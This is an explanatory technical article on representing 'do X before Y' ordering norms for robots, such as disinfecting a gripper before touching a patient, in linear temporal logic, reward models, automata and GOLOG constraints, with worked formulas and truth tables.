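# Representing "do X before Y" norms for robots in linear temporal logic

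## What a "do X before Y" norm asks of a robot

An ordering norm is a rule that allows one action only after another. For example, electricians cut the power before they open a panel, and visitors knock before walking in. Robots that work among people are subject to the same kind of rule. One way to write such rules so that a planning program can use them is in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing how events follow one another in time.

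The running example is a robot on a hospital ward that must disinfect its gripper before it touches a patient. Let *d* stand for "the robot is disinfecting its gripper" and *t* for "the robot is touching the patient". Both are atoms, basic statements that are true or false at every step. A trace lists, in order, the atoms that are true at each step of a run. The robot keeps the norm in the trace "*d*, then *t*" and breaks it in "*t*, then *d*".

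*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. The ward rule is a norm by this definition, since nurses disinfect and also rebuke colleagues who don't. Putting milk in coffee is common, but it is only a preference because nobody demands it of others. The context is the set of circumstances in which the norm applies. The ward rule applies at a bedside but perhaps not in a storeroom with a training dummy. A deontic operator is the logical symbol that marks an action as obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

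A plan specifies what the robot will do. When actions always succeed, a plan can be a fixed list of actions. When they sometimes fail, planners commonly use a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward, a number the robot receives at each step. The plan is then a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. This is a problem for ordering norms, because whether the robot may do Y depends on whether it has already done X, and the present state may not record that.

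### Three things called priority

The word "priority" can be confusing because people use it in three ways. Priority in time determines which of two actions comes first. Priority in rank determines which of two norms the robot follows when it cannot follow both. People also give priority to the later instruction, as lawyers do when a new statute overrides an old one.

Suppose the ward robot has a second norm, to answer a call for help within a minute, and the hospital ranks disinfection above speed. On Monday the head nurse let the robot skip disinfection for a light tap on the shoulder, and on Tuesday she withdrew the exception. The robot's software correctly ranks disinfection above speed and replaces Monday's instruction with Tuesday's. But it records the disinfection norm as "at every visit, disinfect the gripper", without requiring the robot to do so before touching the patient. So the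 robot walks in, touches the patient, disinfects, and leaves. This satisfies its most important norm as recorded and follows its latest instruction, but the robot has still carried whatever was on the gripper to the patient.

Giving the norm more weight would not help, because a weight determines how much a violation counts, and on this record no violation occurred. Even a flawless statement of "disinfect before touching" does not specify what the robot should do when the dispenser is empty and the patient is falling out of bed. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) lists the norms as LTL statements, where the order of actions belongs, and lists their relative importance separately as nonnegative numbers.

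### Why a verdict on each action misses the order

The simplest safety check is a list of permitted actions. The list must include both disinfecting and touching a patient, since touching patients is the robot's job. The good run and the bad run contain the same two actions in a different order, so a check applied to each action separately passes both runs or fails both. Requiring disinfection doesn't help, because the bad run also includes it. Forbidding touch would prevent the violation, but it would also stop the robot from doing its job.

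People who evaluate software agents have met the same problem. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes a step success rate, the share of an agent's steps that match the expected behaviour. It pairs this rate with a measure of how far the agent follows the intended procedure from its start, because steps can each match a correct step and still come in an unsafe order.

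Checking the outcome instead of the actions does no better. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 161 simulated household tasks, gives the example of a robot that has to put an apple on a plate and finds the plate stained. If the robot puts the apple down before wiping the plate, the apple still ends up on a clean plate, so a check of the final state passes the run. IS-Bench therefore attaches each safety condition to a risky step and tests the condition either before or after that step.

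With only a general reminder to think about hazards, Gemini 2.5 Pro met 90.5% of the "after" conditions that came up and 30.3% of the "before" conditions. GPT-4o met 81.5% and 16.7%. The models seem to have missed "before" conditions mostly because they failed to identify the hazards, not because they couldn't put steps in order. When the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify risks before planning, its "before" score rose to 62.9%, and when the prompt listed the safety conditions, it met 92.2% of all conditions. "Before" conditions are also harder to meet, whatever the model, because the robot must satisfy them before the risky step begins, whereas it can satisfy an "after" condition at any later point in the run. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, so the scores are no guide to current models.

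A better check judges an action together with the state the robot would perform it in. *EMBGuard* (2026), which builds guardrails for household robots, uses the 59 IS-Bench tasks whose conditions apply before an action, and checks at each step whether the action is safe given the current state. For instance, wiping a sink is harmless unless a blender is standing in it. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) similarly defines a situational risk as a function of the robot's current beliefs and its next intended action. Its remedy is to make the surroundings safe and then continue the task. This is very close to what an ordering norm requires, since the ward robot should disinfect and then touch the patient rather than refuse to touch the patient at all.

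This works for the blender because the blender is there to be seen. A disinfected gripper may look exactly like a contaminated one.

### Rewards and history

Suppose the robot's planning model records only where the robot and the patient are. At the bedside, neither disinfecting nor touching the patient changes either location. Both runs then stay in the same state from start to finish.

Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of $r_d$ for disinfecting in this state and $r_t$ for touching. The good run and the bad run then both total $r_d + r_t$, whatever the two values are. Planners often discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, which breaks the tie. The good run now totals $r_d + \gamma r_t$ and the bad run $r_t + \gamma r_d$, a difference of $(1-\gamma)(r_d - r_t)$. The designer could therefore favour the right order by making $r_d$ larger than $r_t$, but then the robot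 maximises its reward over a long run by disinfecting repeatedly and never touching anybody. Also, a policy that assigns one action to each state must have the robot either always disinfect or always touch at the bedside, so it cannot represent "first disinfect, then touch".

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. For some pairs of environment and task, no reward that depends only on the state, the action and the next state makes all the acceptable policies, and only those, optimal. In one example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever it chooses. Its state is its position, which doesn't include the direction it chose at the start.

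Their smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Two policies satisfy this, one taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and the other doing the reverse. If both policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states, so the two unwanted policies, which use the same action in both states, are also optimal. The right action in one state depends on the action chosen in the other, and a reward assigned state by state cannot express that dependence.

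The designer can solve this problem by adding one fact to the state, "has disinfected". The bedside before disinfection and the bedside after it are then different states, so the designer can attach a penalty to touching in the first, and an ordinary policy can assign disinfecting to the first and touching to the second. The theorem of Abel and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a fixed environment. They also say that such rewards can express the worth of states of affairs, given an appropriate way to describe them.

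The technique is also old. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) discusses a health-care robot that should earn a reward for visiting the rooms of a ward in a given order. The paper notes that rewarding only the first achievement of a goal takes one extra bit, which records whether the goal has already been true. In its worked example, a two-state model becomes an equivalent four-state model.

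The reply leaves open who works out the extra facts. One bit is enough for the simplest form of the ward rule, but with that bit alone the robot could disinfect once and then touch forty patients. If the hospital wants clean grippers for each patient, the designer has to choose an event that resets the bit and get every case right. Several norms need more bits, and each bit enlarges the model that the planner must solve. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed that finding a good way to extend the state in general "requires considerable cleverness", and they provided an algorithm to do it instead. The designer writes the rewarded behaviour as a formula about the past, such as "coffee has just arrived and somebody had asked for it", and the algorithm labels each state with as much history as the formula needs.

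Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, do this with automata. An automaton is a finite machine that reads a trace one step at a time and changes its own state as it reads. One of their examples is an ordering norm, that a robot may enter a restricted area only after getting permission, and their formula for it calls for a new permission before each new entry. For the simplest ward rule, with one action per step, the automaton needs three states:

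| Automaton state | Robot disinfects | Robot touches the patient | Robot does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet disinfected | Disinfected | Violated | Not yet disinfected |
| Disinfected | Disinfected | Disinfected | Disinfected |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The planner then works on pairs of world states and automaton states. The single bedside state becomes three, and a penalty for entering "violated" is an ordinary reward on the present state. The first two rows correspond to the "has disinfected" bit, but here a procedure derived it from a formula. The procedure of Brafman and colleagues also yields the smallest extended model that suffices, and a designer who adds another norm can build its automaton separately and attach it. In the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though Brafman and colleagues report that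 it is usually manageable. The designer still has to write the right formula, because one that requires only a single disinfection yields an automaton that lets the robot disinfect once and then touch all forty patients.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and some researchers have proposed using it to teach machines human values. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argued against relying on it and called for systems that represent norms explicitly. Kasenberg restated part of this argument a year later, writing that learned rewards may be unable to represent temporally complex norms and are hard for people to read. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) still gives these two limitations as the reason for inferring norms in LTL.

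The first complaint holds only for a reward over states that lack the relevant history. If the state includes a "has disinfected" bit, the learner can learn a good penalty for touching before disinfecting. But somebody had to know to record disinfection, and that knowledge is already a large part of the norm. The complaint about reading still holds, since a table of numbers over enlarged states can produce the right behaviour without anyone being able to find the rule in it.

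### What human norms demand of a representation

Malle and colleagues start from the psychology of human norms and name six properties that a machine would have to represent. Norms can be prescriptions, prohibitions or permissions. They depend on context; when the researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were unique to one scene. Most of the community complies with them. They vary in how strongly people demand compliance, from "it is suggested" to "it is required". When norms conflict, their strength determines which one gives way. The norms of a context form a structure, probably a network with widely shared norms at its core. In the notation Malle and colleagues prefer, a deontic operator relates an action to a context and takes a value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed).

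Order is not one of the six. Three of them, prevalence, strength of demand and network structure, are independent of it. If the ward rule were reversed, so that the robot had to touch first and disinfect afterwards, a community could follow it just as widely and insist on it just as firmly. Conflict resolution is about which norm ranks higher, although the algorithm that Malle and colleagues cite for it represents norms in LTL.

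Context is the most promising part of the notation for expressing the ordering norm. If "the robot has not yet disinfected" can be part of a context, then touching in that context gets the value 0 and the norm fits the notation. But the notation does not supply the extra bit that records whether the robot has disinfected. Malle and colleagues list time among the ingredients of context, but their example is morning versus evening, not the robot's recent actions. They also warn that many of the relations that identify a context unfold over different time scales, and they judged that machines in 2019 could not yet recognize such relations.

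The type of norm also matters, because on their account a prescription creates a goal, while a prohibition stops the pursuit of one. An ordering norm written as "no touching before disinfection" will stop the robot at the bedside but give it no reason to disinfect. That reason has to come from elsewhere, for example from a task that requires touch and a planner that can work out that disinfecting first would make touching permissible. If the norm is written only as a prescription to disinfect, the robot can again comply by disinfecting on its way out.

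*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a later version of the scheme, with slots for the community, the context, the action, the deontic operator with its force, and the prevalence. This version has no slot for order, though one norm the paper mentions is to hold out a hand for a handshake after the other person has done so. The word "after" would have to be part of the description of the action or the context.

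## Choosing how to describe the actions

An LTL formula is evaluated on a trace, which records only the atoms that hold at each step. If a good run and a bad run produce the same trace, no formula can distinguish them. The designer therefore has to decide what *d* and *t* stand for before writing any formula. "Disinfecting" and "touching" are too imprecise, because a dispenser can run with no fluid in it, a touch can last a minute, and a ward may have three grippers and twenty patients.

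### Events and states

Touching can be represented as a state, which lasts as long as the contact, or as an event, the moment when contact begins. Suppose contact with a patient makes the gripper unclean, and the robot takes a pulse for thirty steps. If the norm requires a clean gripper at every step of touching, the robot violates it at the second step, because the gripper has already touched the patient. A norm that requires a clean gripper only when touching starts correctly allows this run. But if the robot moves its gripper from a mother's arm to her newborn without losing contact, "starts touching a patient" becomes true only once, and the norm wrongly allows the run. To prevent this, the designer needs a separate event for each patient.

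Atoms in LTL describe states, so the designer has to build events out of them. Chechik and Păun (1999), in *Events in Property Patterns*, define "*A* becomes true" as "*A* is false now and true at the next step", or $\neg A \wedge \bigcirc A$. This formula is true one step before the change, so it is easy to test the wrong step. Chechik and Păun start from a correct formula for "*P* never happens between *Q* and *R*", replace the states *Q* and *R* with events, and need three corrections before the formula works again. On the ward, a similar mistake could make a formula accept a gripper that was clean one step before contact but dirty at contact.

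The operator "next" can also make the verdict depend on how often the software logs. In a trace where *a* is true and then false, "next *a*" is false at the first step. If the software logs that step twice, "next *a*" becomes true at the first step, although nothing in the world has changed. Chechik and Păun give theorems for checking that a formula is unaffected by such repetition, and apply them to their own event formulas.

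Another approach takes events as given and builds states from them. Magee and Kramer (2015), in *Concurrency*, define a fluent by the events that switch it on, the events that switch it off, and its initial value. In their example, an "on" event switches a light on, and an "off" event or a power cut switches it off. For the ward, the designer could define "clean" as a fluent that switches on when disinfection ends and switches off on contact with a patient.

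According to Imperial College London's *A.5 FLTL*, a fluent with no stated initial value starts out false. That default is safe for "clean", but if the designer defines "contaminated" instead and forgets to set its initial value, the robot starts its shift with a gripper that counts as clean.

An action can also be treated as a fluent. In *Synthesis of Run-To-Completion Controllers for Discrete Event Systems* (2020), each action makes its own fluent true, and any other action makes that fluent false. Under this definition, "disinfecting" is already false when the robot touches the patient, so a norm that required it at that moment would rule out every run with such contact. The norm has to refer to "clean", which stays true after the disinfecting action.

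### Actions that take time

Disinfectant takes time to work. If *d* becomes true when the dispenser starts, the robot can start the dispenser, touch the patient at the next step, and still satisfy the norm. *Timing Semantics for Abstraction and Execution of Synthesized High-Level Robot Control* (Raman, Piterman and colleagues, 2015) therefore uses one atom for starting an action and another, which the robot senses, for its completion. The ward rule requires disinfection to be complete before contact begins, so *d* should mark the end of disinfection and *t* the start of contact. If *t* instead marked the start of the arm's movement, the norm would forbid the robot to make a harmless reach towards the patient while the gripper dries. If *t* marked the end of the pulse reading, the norm would allow the robot to take hold of the patient with a dirty gripper, as long as it disinfected the gripper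 before the reading ended.

A robot can break a norm while carrying out a plan that satisfies it. In an example from Raman and colleagues, a robot must go from room 1 to room 2 and turn on its camera, but the camera must never be on in room 1. The plan moves in one step from "room 1, camera off" to "room 2, camera on". If the software starts both actions together, the camera comes on while the robot is still in room 1, a state that the plan doesn't contain. The ward robot has the same problem if one step takes it from "dirty and away from the patient" to "clean and touching", because the arm may reach the patient before the disinfectant has worked.

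Raman and colleagues compare three ways of handling this:

- Treat actions as instantaneous and carry out movement first. This is the simplest model, but the robot responds late to what it senses, and slow actions can still produce unchecked states.
- Divide actions into fast and slow ones and check the state in between, when only the fast ones have finished. The robot then has to ignore some changes around it until the step is over.
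- Give starting and completion separate atoms. This allows any durations, at the price of more atoms and an assumption that an action eventually finishes unless the robot changes its mind.

Fang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Execution of High-Level Collaborative Tasks for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, also distinguish performing an action from having completed it. They drop "next" from their logic because it has no clear meaning when actions vary in length. Raman and colleagues keep it because the control software runs in steps. Either choice works, but a designer who keeps "next" has to define what one step is.

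An action can finish without succeeding. If the dispenser is empty, the pump can run its full cycle and the software can report completion while the gripper stays dirty. The atom for disinfection should therefore depend on evidence of the result, such as a fluid sensor reading. For touching, it is safer not to require such evidence. If *t* is true only when a pressure sensor confirms contact, a light brush against the patient with a dirty gripper does not violate the norm when the sensor misses it. When sensors are unreliable, it makes sense to define X narrowly and Y broadly, even though this will block some good runs.

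### Which robot acts

With two robots on the ward, the trace "*d*, then *t*" can come from one robot disinfecting its gripper and the other touching the patient. Fang and colleagues deal with this by attaching labels, called bindings, to actions. Every robot with a given label must perform the actions that carry it, and robots keep their labels for the whole task. If disinfecting and touching carry the same label, the robot that touches the patient must also disinfect its gripper.

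Some norms require only that somebody does X before Y. For example, a robot may give a drug only after someone has checked the patient's allergies. A shared label would block a good run in which one robot checks the allergies and another gives the drug, so the two actions need different labels here.

The designer also has to choose whether a condition refers to all robots with a label or at least one. Suppose the norm is that if the robots labelled 1 touch the patient, they must be clean. One of them touches the patient with a dirty gripper while another waits in the corridor. If the condition means that all of them are touching the patient, it is false, so the run satisfies the norm despite the dirty gripper. In the logic of Fang and colleagues, $\varphi^{1}$ means that all robots labelled 1 satisfy $\varphi$, and $\neg(\neg\varphi^{1})$ means that at least one does. Safety norms usually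 need the "at least one" form in their condition.

### When a clean gripper stops being clean

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *5 Moments for Hand Hygiene* addresses this question for hospital staff. It tells them to clean their hands immediately before touching a patient and, before a procedure such as an injection, to touch nothing else in the patient's surroundings once their hands are clean. If the ward robot gives injections, contact with any bed rail should therefore make "clean" false.

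For an ordinary touch, it matters whose bed rail it is. The guidance uses the idea of a patient zone, which contains the patient and the surfaces around them, including the bed rails. Bogdanovic, Petralito and colleagues (2019) explain in *Exploring healthcare providers' mental models of the infection prevention "patient zone"* that staff should clean their hands on entering and leaving the zone. A robot that disinfects, lowers the patient's own rail and then takes their pulse has entered the zone with a clean gripper. But a neighbour's rail is outside the zone, since *What Healthcare Workers Should Know about Environmental Bacterial Contamination* counts other patients' zones as part of the general healthcare area. A single atom for "touches a bed rail" can't handle both cases. If touching any rail switches "clean" off, the norm blocks the good run with the patient's own rail, and if it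 doesn't, the norm allows the bad run with the neighbour's rail.

The people who follow the rule may disagree on what it covers. Bogdanovic and colleagues asked five nurses and five physicians to sort 32 items as inside or outside the patient zone. All ten agreed on only seven items. Excluding curtains and partition walls, on which two infection-control experts disagreed, 68% of the participants' answers matched the experts'. Most of their mistakes were to place an outside item inside the zone, and only four of the ten correctly placed the stethoscope outside. If the designer copied that mistake, the robot could handle a shared stethoscope and then touch a patient with a gripper that still counted as clean. Ten people from one ward are a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to take the list of events from a single nurse.

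### One formula for each gripper and patient

LTL is propositional, meaning that its atoms have no internal parts. "Gripper 2 touches patient 7" is one symbol, and nothing in the logic connects it with "gripper 2 touches patient 8". The designer can express "for each patient" only by writing a separate atom and a separate formula for each patient. With 3 grippers and 20 patients, the numbers are as follows:

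| What the atoms distinguish | Atoms | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Only disinfecting and touching | 2 | 1 |
| Which gripper | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 |
| Which gripper and which patient | 3 + 60 = 63 | 60 |
| Also whose bed rail the gripper touches | 3 + 60 + 60 = 123 | 60 |

With only two atoms, the robot can disinfect its left gripper, touch the patient with its right, and still satisfy the formula. Six atoms prevent that, but they don't distinguish a second touch of the same patient from a first touch of the next. With 123 atoms the designer can state the zone rule, but each formula then has to list the other nineteen patients and their rails, because contact with any of them contaminates the gripper. If a twenty-first patient is admitted, the designer has to write three new formulas and edit the existing sixty.

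Object-oriented versions of the logic avoid this. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, replace atoms with predicates that take objects as arguments. Their test case is a shopping robot with an ordering norm, to pay for things before leaving the store with them:

$$\langle o \rangle.\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg(\mathit{leave} \wedge \mathit{holding}(o) \wedge \neg \mathit{bought}(o))$$

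**G** means "always", and *o* stands for any object for sale. The formula contains no operator for "before". The order is in the predicate *bought*, which is true of an object once the robot has paid for it. The ward rule can take the same form:

$$\langle g, p \rangle.\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg(\mathit{startsTouching}(g,p) \wedge \neg \mathit{cleanFor}(g,p))$$

This one formula replaces sixty and needs no editing when a patient arrives. Because *g* occurs in both predicates, the gripper that touches must be the one that is clean. The formula reduces writing and upkeep, but the software still has to work out *cleanFor* for sixty pairs.

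The angle brackets mark variables as "costly", which means that the cost of breaking the norm is the number of pairs for which the robot breaks it. With an ordinary "for all", the robot either keeps the norm or breaks it, so after one dirty touch it would have nothing more to lose by touching the other nineteen patients. A designer who joins the sixty LTL formulas with "and" into a single norm creates the same problem. (How the length of a violation should affect its cost is a separate question, for the weighing of norms.)

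A related system, described in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), lets people add norms in ordinary English. But its language component handles only "always" and "eventually", and predicates with at most one argument, which excludes *startsTouching(g, p)* and any formula with "until". It could handle "Never touch a patient with a gripper that is not clean" with *g* as the only variable, but the norm would then not specify which patient the gripper is clean for.

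### Constraints over GOLOG programs

Claßen and Delgrande (2020), in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, use a richer description of actions. They work in the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is the sequence of actions performed so far, and in GOLOG, a programming language built on that logic that combines simple actions into complex ones through sequence, choice and tests. Actions take objects as parameters and can have "aspects", such as "gently", so closing a door gently automatically counts as closing it. In LTL, "closes" and "closes gently" are unrelated atoms until the designer adds a formula to connect them.

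A deontic constraint has the form $\delta \Rightarrow \gamma$, which means that an agent committed to doing $\delta$ ought to do $\gamma$. For example, a household robot should leave a valuable vase alone, but if it has to move the vase, it should do so gently. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies when the robot is breaking the first.

Claßen and Delgrande turn such rules into a ranking of possible futures. Leaving the vase alone satisfies both rules and gets rank 0. The rule about moving gently applies only when the robot breaks the rule against touching, so the method tests it again on its own. Moving the vase gently satisfies it and gets rank 1, while moving it roughly gets rank 2. The ranks add up over a run, so a later good action can't cancel an earlier bad one. The planner looks for the run with the lowest total.

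A variant of the constraint, $\delta \Rightarrow_b \gamma$, requires $\gamma$ immediately before $\delta$, so the ward rule is $\mathit{touch} \Rightarrow_b \mathit{disinfect}$. Claßen and Delgrande compile such constraints into the action theory, the set of axioms that describe what each action changes. For the ward rule, the compiled theory contains a fact, *Did[disinfect]*, that is true when the robot's last action was to disinfect. Touching adds a penalty of 1 to a running total if that fact is false and 0 if it is true. An ordinary planner can then minimise the total without special support for norms.

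*Did[disinfect]* is much like the "has disinfected" bit, except that it lasts for only one action. If the robot disinfects, raises its arm and then touches the patient, it violates the constraint even though the run is good. Their follow-up, *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2021), lets a constraint look ahead over *k* actions. In their example with *k* = 3, the compiled theory checks whether the required action was either of the last two. But because *k* is a number of actions rather than a length of time, a programmer who splits "raise the arm" into three smaller movements can make a good run violate the constraint.

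GOLOG's "pick" operator, which means "some", lets one constraint cover all twenty patients, but each "pick" applies to only one side of a constraint. The constraint "if touching with some gripper, first disinfect some gripper" therefore allows the robot to disinfect its left gripper and then touch a patient with its right one. To prevent this, the designer needs a separate constraint for each gripper, which takes three constraints instead of sixty.

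The ranking can also have unwanted effects. Claßen and Delgrande point out that, in this system, "don't eat with your hands" and "eat pizza with your hands" together imply that one ought not to eat pizza at all. On the ward, "wear a glove to touch patients" and "examine skin without a glove" would make every skin examination less than ideal.

| What the designer wants to express | LTL | Constraints over GOLOG programs |
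|---|---|---|
| X at any earlier time | Easy, with no limit on the gap | Only immediately before, or within *k* actions |
| How the robot performs an action | A new atom and a linking formula | Built in |
| Many patients | One formula for each gripper and patient | One constraint for each gripper |
| What to do after a breach | Further norms, with weights to rank them | The ranking follows from the rules |
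| Several robots | Possible with bindings | Not covered |

For the ward rule, the unlimited gap matters most, because a robot often does several things between the dispenser and the bed, so LTL suits it better. The constraints are better for rules about manner and exceptions. Both papers prove that the compiled theory gives the correct totals, but neither tests the method on a robot. The two approaches can also be combined, as in *Controller Synthesis for Golog Programs over Finite Domains* (2021), which adds temporal constraints to GOLOG programs.

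### A checklist for a set of atoms

- Write down pairs of short runs, one that the hospital would accept and one that it would reject. If both runs in a pair give the same trace, an atom is missing.
- For every atom, name the sensor reading or software signal that makes it true and the one that makes it false.
- Run the dispenser empty, and interrupt it halfway. "Clean" should stay false both times.
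- Swap the grippers, the robots and the patients in a good run. The trace should change wherever the verdict should.
- Switch the robot on and check the value of every atom before it has done anything.
- Log the same run at twice the rate. The verdict should stay the same.
- Have infection-control staff write the list of events that end "clean", separately for ordinary touches and for procedures.
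- Remove any atom that none of the pairs needs, because extra atoms can enlarge the planner's task.

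## Writing the rule as a temporal-logic formula

Several short LTL formulas look like good translations of the ward rule. They give the same result on simple good and bad runs but different results on less obvious ones, such as a run in which the robot touches nobody. To choose between them, the designer needs to know exactly what each operator means. As before, *d* marks the end of disinfection and *t* the start of contact with a patient.

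### The operators

LTL takes "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) from propositional logic. It adds two basic temporal operators, "next" ($\bigcirc$, which many papers write as $\mathbf{X}$) and "until" ($\mathbf{U}$). Each formula is true or false at each step of a trace. Number the steps from 0, and let *n* be the last step of the run. Then:

- An atom is true at step *i* if the trace lists it there.
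- $\bigcirc\varphi$ is true at step *i* if there is a step *i* + 1 and $\varphi$ is true at it.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ is true at step *i* if $\psi$ is true at some step *j*, with $i \le j \le n$, and $\varphi$ is true at every step from *i* up to but not including *j*.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The remaining operators are abbreviations:

| Operator | Definition | Meaning |
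|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{F}\varphi$, "eventually" | $\mathit{true}\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step |
| $\mathbf{G}\varphi$, "always" | $\neg\mathbf{F}\neg\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true now and at every later step |
| $\varphi\,\mathbf{W}\,\psi$, "weak until" | $(\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi) \vee \mathbf{G}\varphi$ | Like "until", but $\psi$ may never come true if $\varphi$ stays true |
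| $\varphi\,\mathbf{R}\,\psi$, "release" | $\psi\,\mathbf{W}\,(\varphi \wedge \psi)$ | $\psi$ stays true up to and including a step where $\varphi$ is true, or throughout |

The step *j* in the definition of "until" can be the present step, so if $\psi$ is already true, $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ is true whatever $\varphi$ is. $\varphi$ doesn't have to become false when $\psi$ becomes true, because the definition only requires $\varphi$ to be true before step *j*.

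### From "no touching until disinfected" to a formula

The English phrase translates almost word for word into

$$\neg t\;\mathbf{W}\;d$$

If the robot waits, disinfects and then touches the patient, the atom *d* is true at step 1 and *t* is false at step 0, the only earlier step, so the trace satisfies the formula. If the robot instead touches the patient at step 0, disinfecting later cannot make the trace satisfy the formula.

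The English word "until" leaves open whether the robot has to disinfect at all. The strong version, $\neg t\,\mathbf{U}\,d$, is equivalent to $(\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d) \wedge \mathbf{F}d$, so it requires the robot to disinfect its gripper even on a shift when nobody needs touching. If the robot can't disinfect because the dispenser is empty all day, it violates the norm even if it touches nobody.

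*A Framework for Motion Planning with Temporal Logic Precedence Specifications* (You, Luna and Summers, 2026) covers the same choice for robots that must collect a key before passing through a door. It uses release when keys are optional and strong until when the robot must collect every key. The two versions are equivalent if the robot can't reach its goal without all the keys. Likewise, on the ward, $\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d$ and $\neg t\,\mathbf{U}\,d$ have the same truth value in any run that includes a touch, so a designer who tests only such runs won't notice having chosen the wrong formula.

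The release version of the ward rule is $d\,\mathbf{R}\,\neg t$. It forbids touching up to and including the step where disinfection ends, so *d* must come strictly earlier than *t*. The weak-until version, $\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d$, also allows both atoms to first become true in the same step. The trace doesn't show which came first in that case, so release is usually the better choice for a safety norm.

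The rule can also look backwards from the touch:

$$\mathbf{G}(t \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,d)$$

Here $\mathbf{O}$ ("once") means now or at some earlier step. The formula is equivalent to $\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d$ at the start of a trace, but many people will find the version with $\mathbf{O}$ easier to read, because it can be read as "whenever the robot touches a patient, it has disinfected".

Writing the rule in the past tense can also have a computational advantage. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that formulas about the past have the same expressive power on finite traces as formulas about the future, and that using them gives an exponential improvement in computing the automaton. Converting between the two kinds takes a lot of computation, so the designer has to write the rule in the past tense from the start to benefit. The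 gain hardly matters for a rule as small as this one.

### A new disinfection for each touch

All four formulas let the robot disinfect once and then touch forty patients. To require a new disinfection for each touch, the designer can start the rule again after every touch:

$$(\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\big(t \rightarrow \bigcirc(\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d)\big)$$

The first part covers the first touch. Under the second part, after any touch, the robot may not touch again from the next step on until it has disinfected again. Without the "next", this restriction would apply at the step of the touch itself, where *t* is already true, so the robot would have to disinfect at that same step.

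This formula works on infinite traces but can fail on finite ones. Computer scientists first used temporal logic for programs that keep running, such as operating systems, whose infinite traces always have a next step. A robot's run ends, and if it ends with a touch, there is no next step. Then $\bigcirc(\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d)$ is false, so the whole formula is false even for "*d*, then *t*". A planner that works with this formula may add a pointless waiting step after the last touch, or report that no plan exists if the run has to stop there.

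The solution is the weak "next", $\bigcirc_w$, which is true at the last step whatever follows it in the formula:

$$(\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\big(t \rightarrow \bigcirc_w(\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d)\big)$$

Some tools avoid finite traces by repeating the last state forever. That would turn "*d*, then *t*" into one disinfection followed by endless touches, which the formula would again reject. Adding idle steps at the end, in which neither atom is true, avoids this problem.

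Other formulas also change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}d$ means that the robot disinfects again and again. On a finite trace, it means only that *d* is true at the last step, so a robot can satisfy it by disinfecting once, at the end. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) shows that LTL on finite traces is less expressive than it first seems. For example, no LTL formula can express that the total number of touches is even. The paper proposes a more expressive logic that requires essentially no extra computation, but the ward rule doesn't need it.

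### Testing the formulas on traces

The table evaluates the formulas on seven short traces. "Neither" is a single idle step, and "both at once" is a single step in which *d* and *t* are both true. The "new *d*" column uses the version with weak "next". The last column uses a tempting formula that seems to mean "disinfect, and later touch".

| Trace | $\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d$ | $\neg t\,\mathbf{U}\,d$ | $d\,\mathbf{R}\,\neg t$ | $\mathbf{G}(t \rightarrow \mathbf{O}d)$ | New *d* for each touch | $\mathbf{F}(d \wedge \mathbf{F}t)$ |
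|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d*, *t* | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *t*, *d* | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| *d* alone | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| neither | yes | **no** | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| both at once | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| *d*, *t*, *t* | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| *t*, *d*, *t* | no | no | no | no | no | **yes** |

The bold entries are wrong for the ward rule. Whether "both at once" and "*d*, *t*, *t*" are acceptable depends on what the hospital wants.

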